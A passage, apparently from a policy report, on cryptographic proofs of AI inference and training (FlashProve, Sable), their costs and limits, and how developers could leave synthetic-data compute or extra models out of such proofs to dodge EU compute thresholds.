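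By default, the proof checks only one token of the reply, although it can check them all. The version of the model it checks calculates with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but can change the output. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the whole-number version's first choices, and no reply matched at every token. To use these proofs routinely, a company would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test.

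Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system with different trade-offs. Its proofs cover every token of a reply and the random choices made in writing it. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and one for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes. Solberg says they suit auditors and models whose parameters are already public.

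Nobody has proved a large training run at anything like these rates. Even at 70 times the original compute, a complete proof for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 2.2 billion H100-hours, or more than eight months on Meta's 350,000 H100s. Proving one step in every thousand would add only 7 percent to the original compute, so sampling is more promising.

Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) reports that regulators and auditors might use FlashProve to check a company's commitments, including those about how it uses its computing capacity. The proofs could show that a model produced the replies in a developer's logs, but not who received them. A developer that used the same model to write training data would get equally valid proofs, so FlashProve can't distinguish serving customers from generating synthetic data.

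### Work outside the proof

A proof of training shows that a developer did at least the work the proof describes, but a developer near a compute threshold gains by leaving work out of it.

The compute used to generate synthetic data is the easiest to leave out. In the earlier example, a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text and kept the best tenth. If it then trains a new model on that text with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the transcript will contain the text but not the computation that produced it. Every test would confirm 3 × 10^24 FLOP, although the total by the EU's count is 1.1 × 10^25 if the text stays private. A regulator would need to ask where the data came from and require records of how it was generated too.

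A developer could also train two models, submit a valid proof for the smaller one and sell access to the larger. If the proof of training ended in the same commitment that the developer used for its proofs of inference, customers could check that they were using the model the regulator had examined. This check wouldn't cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use, because no outsider sees its replies.

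Shavit encourages companies to publish hashes of their training transcripts, but accepts that this would not prove they had disclosed every model they trained. Finding undisclosed models takes chip inspections or compute accounting, and both require a reliable list of who owns the chips.

In the dispute imagined earlier, a developer said that 14 million of its 21 million rented H100-hours had gone to serving customers. A sound proof of training would show that the declared run could produce the model, so the Commission could no longer assume that all 21 million hours had gone into training it. But the developer would still have to account for the 14 million hours, which it could have used to generate the model's training data or to train a second model.
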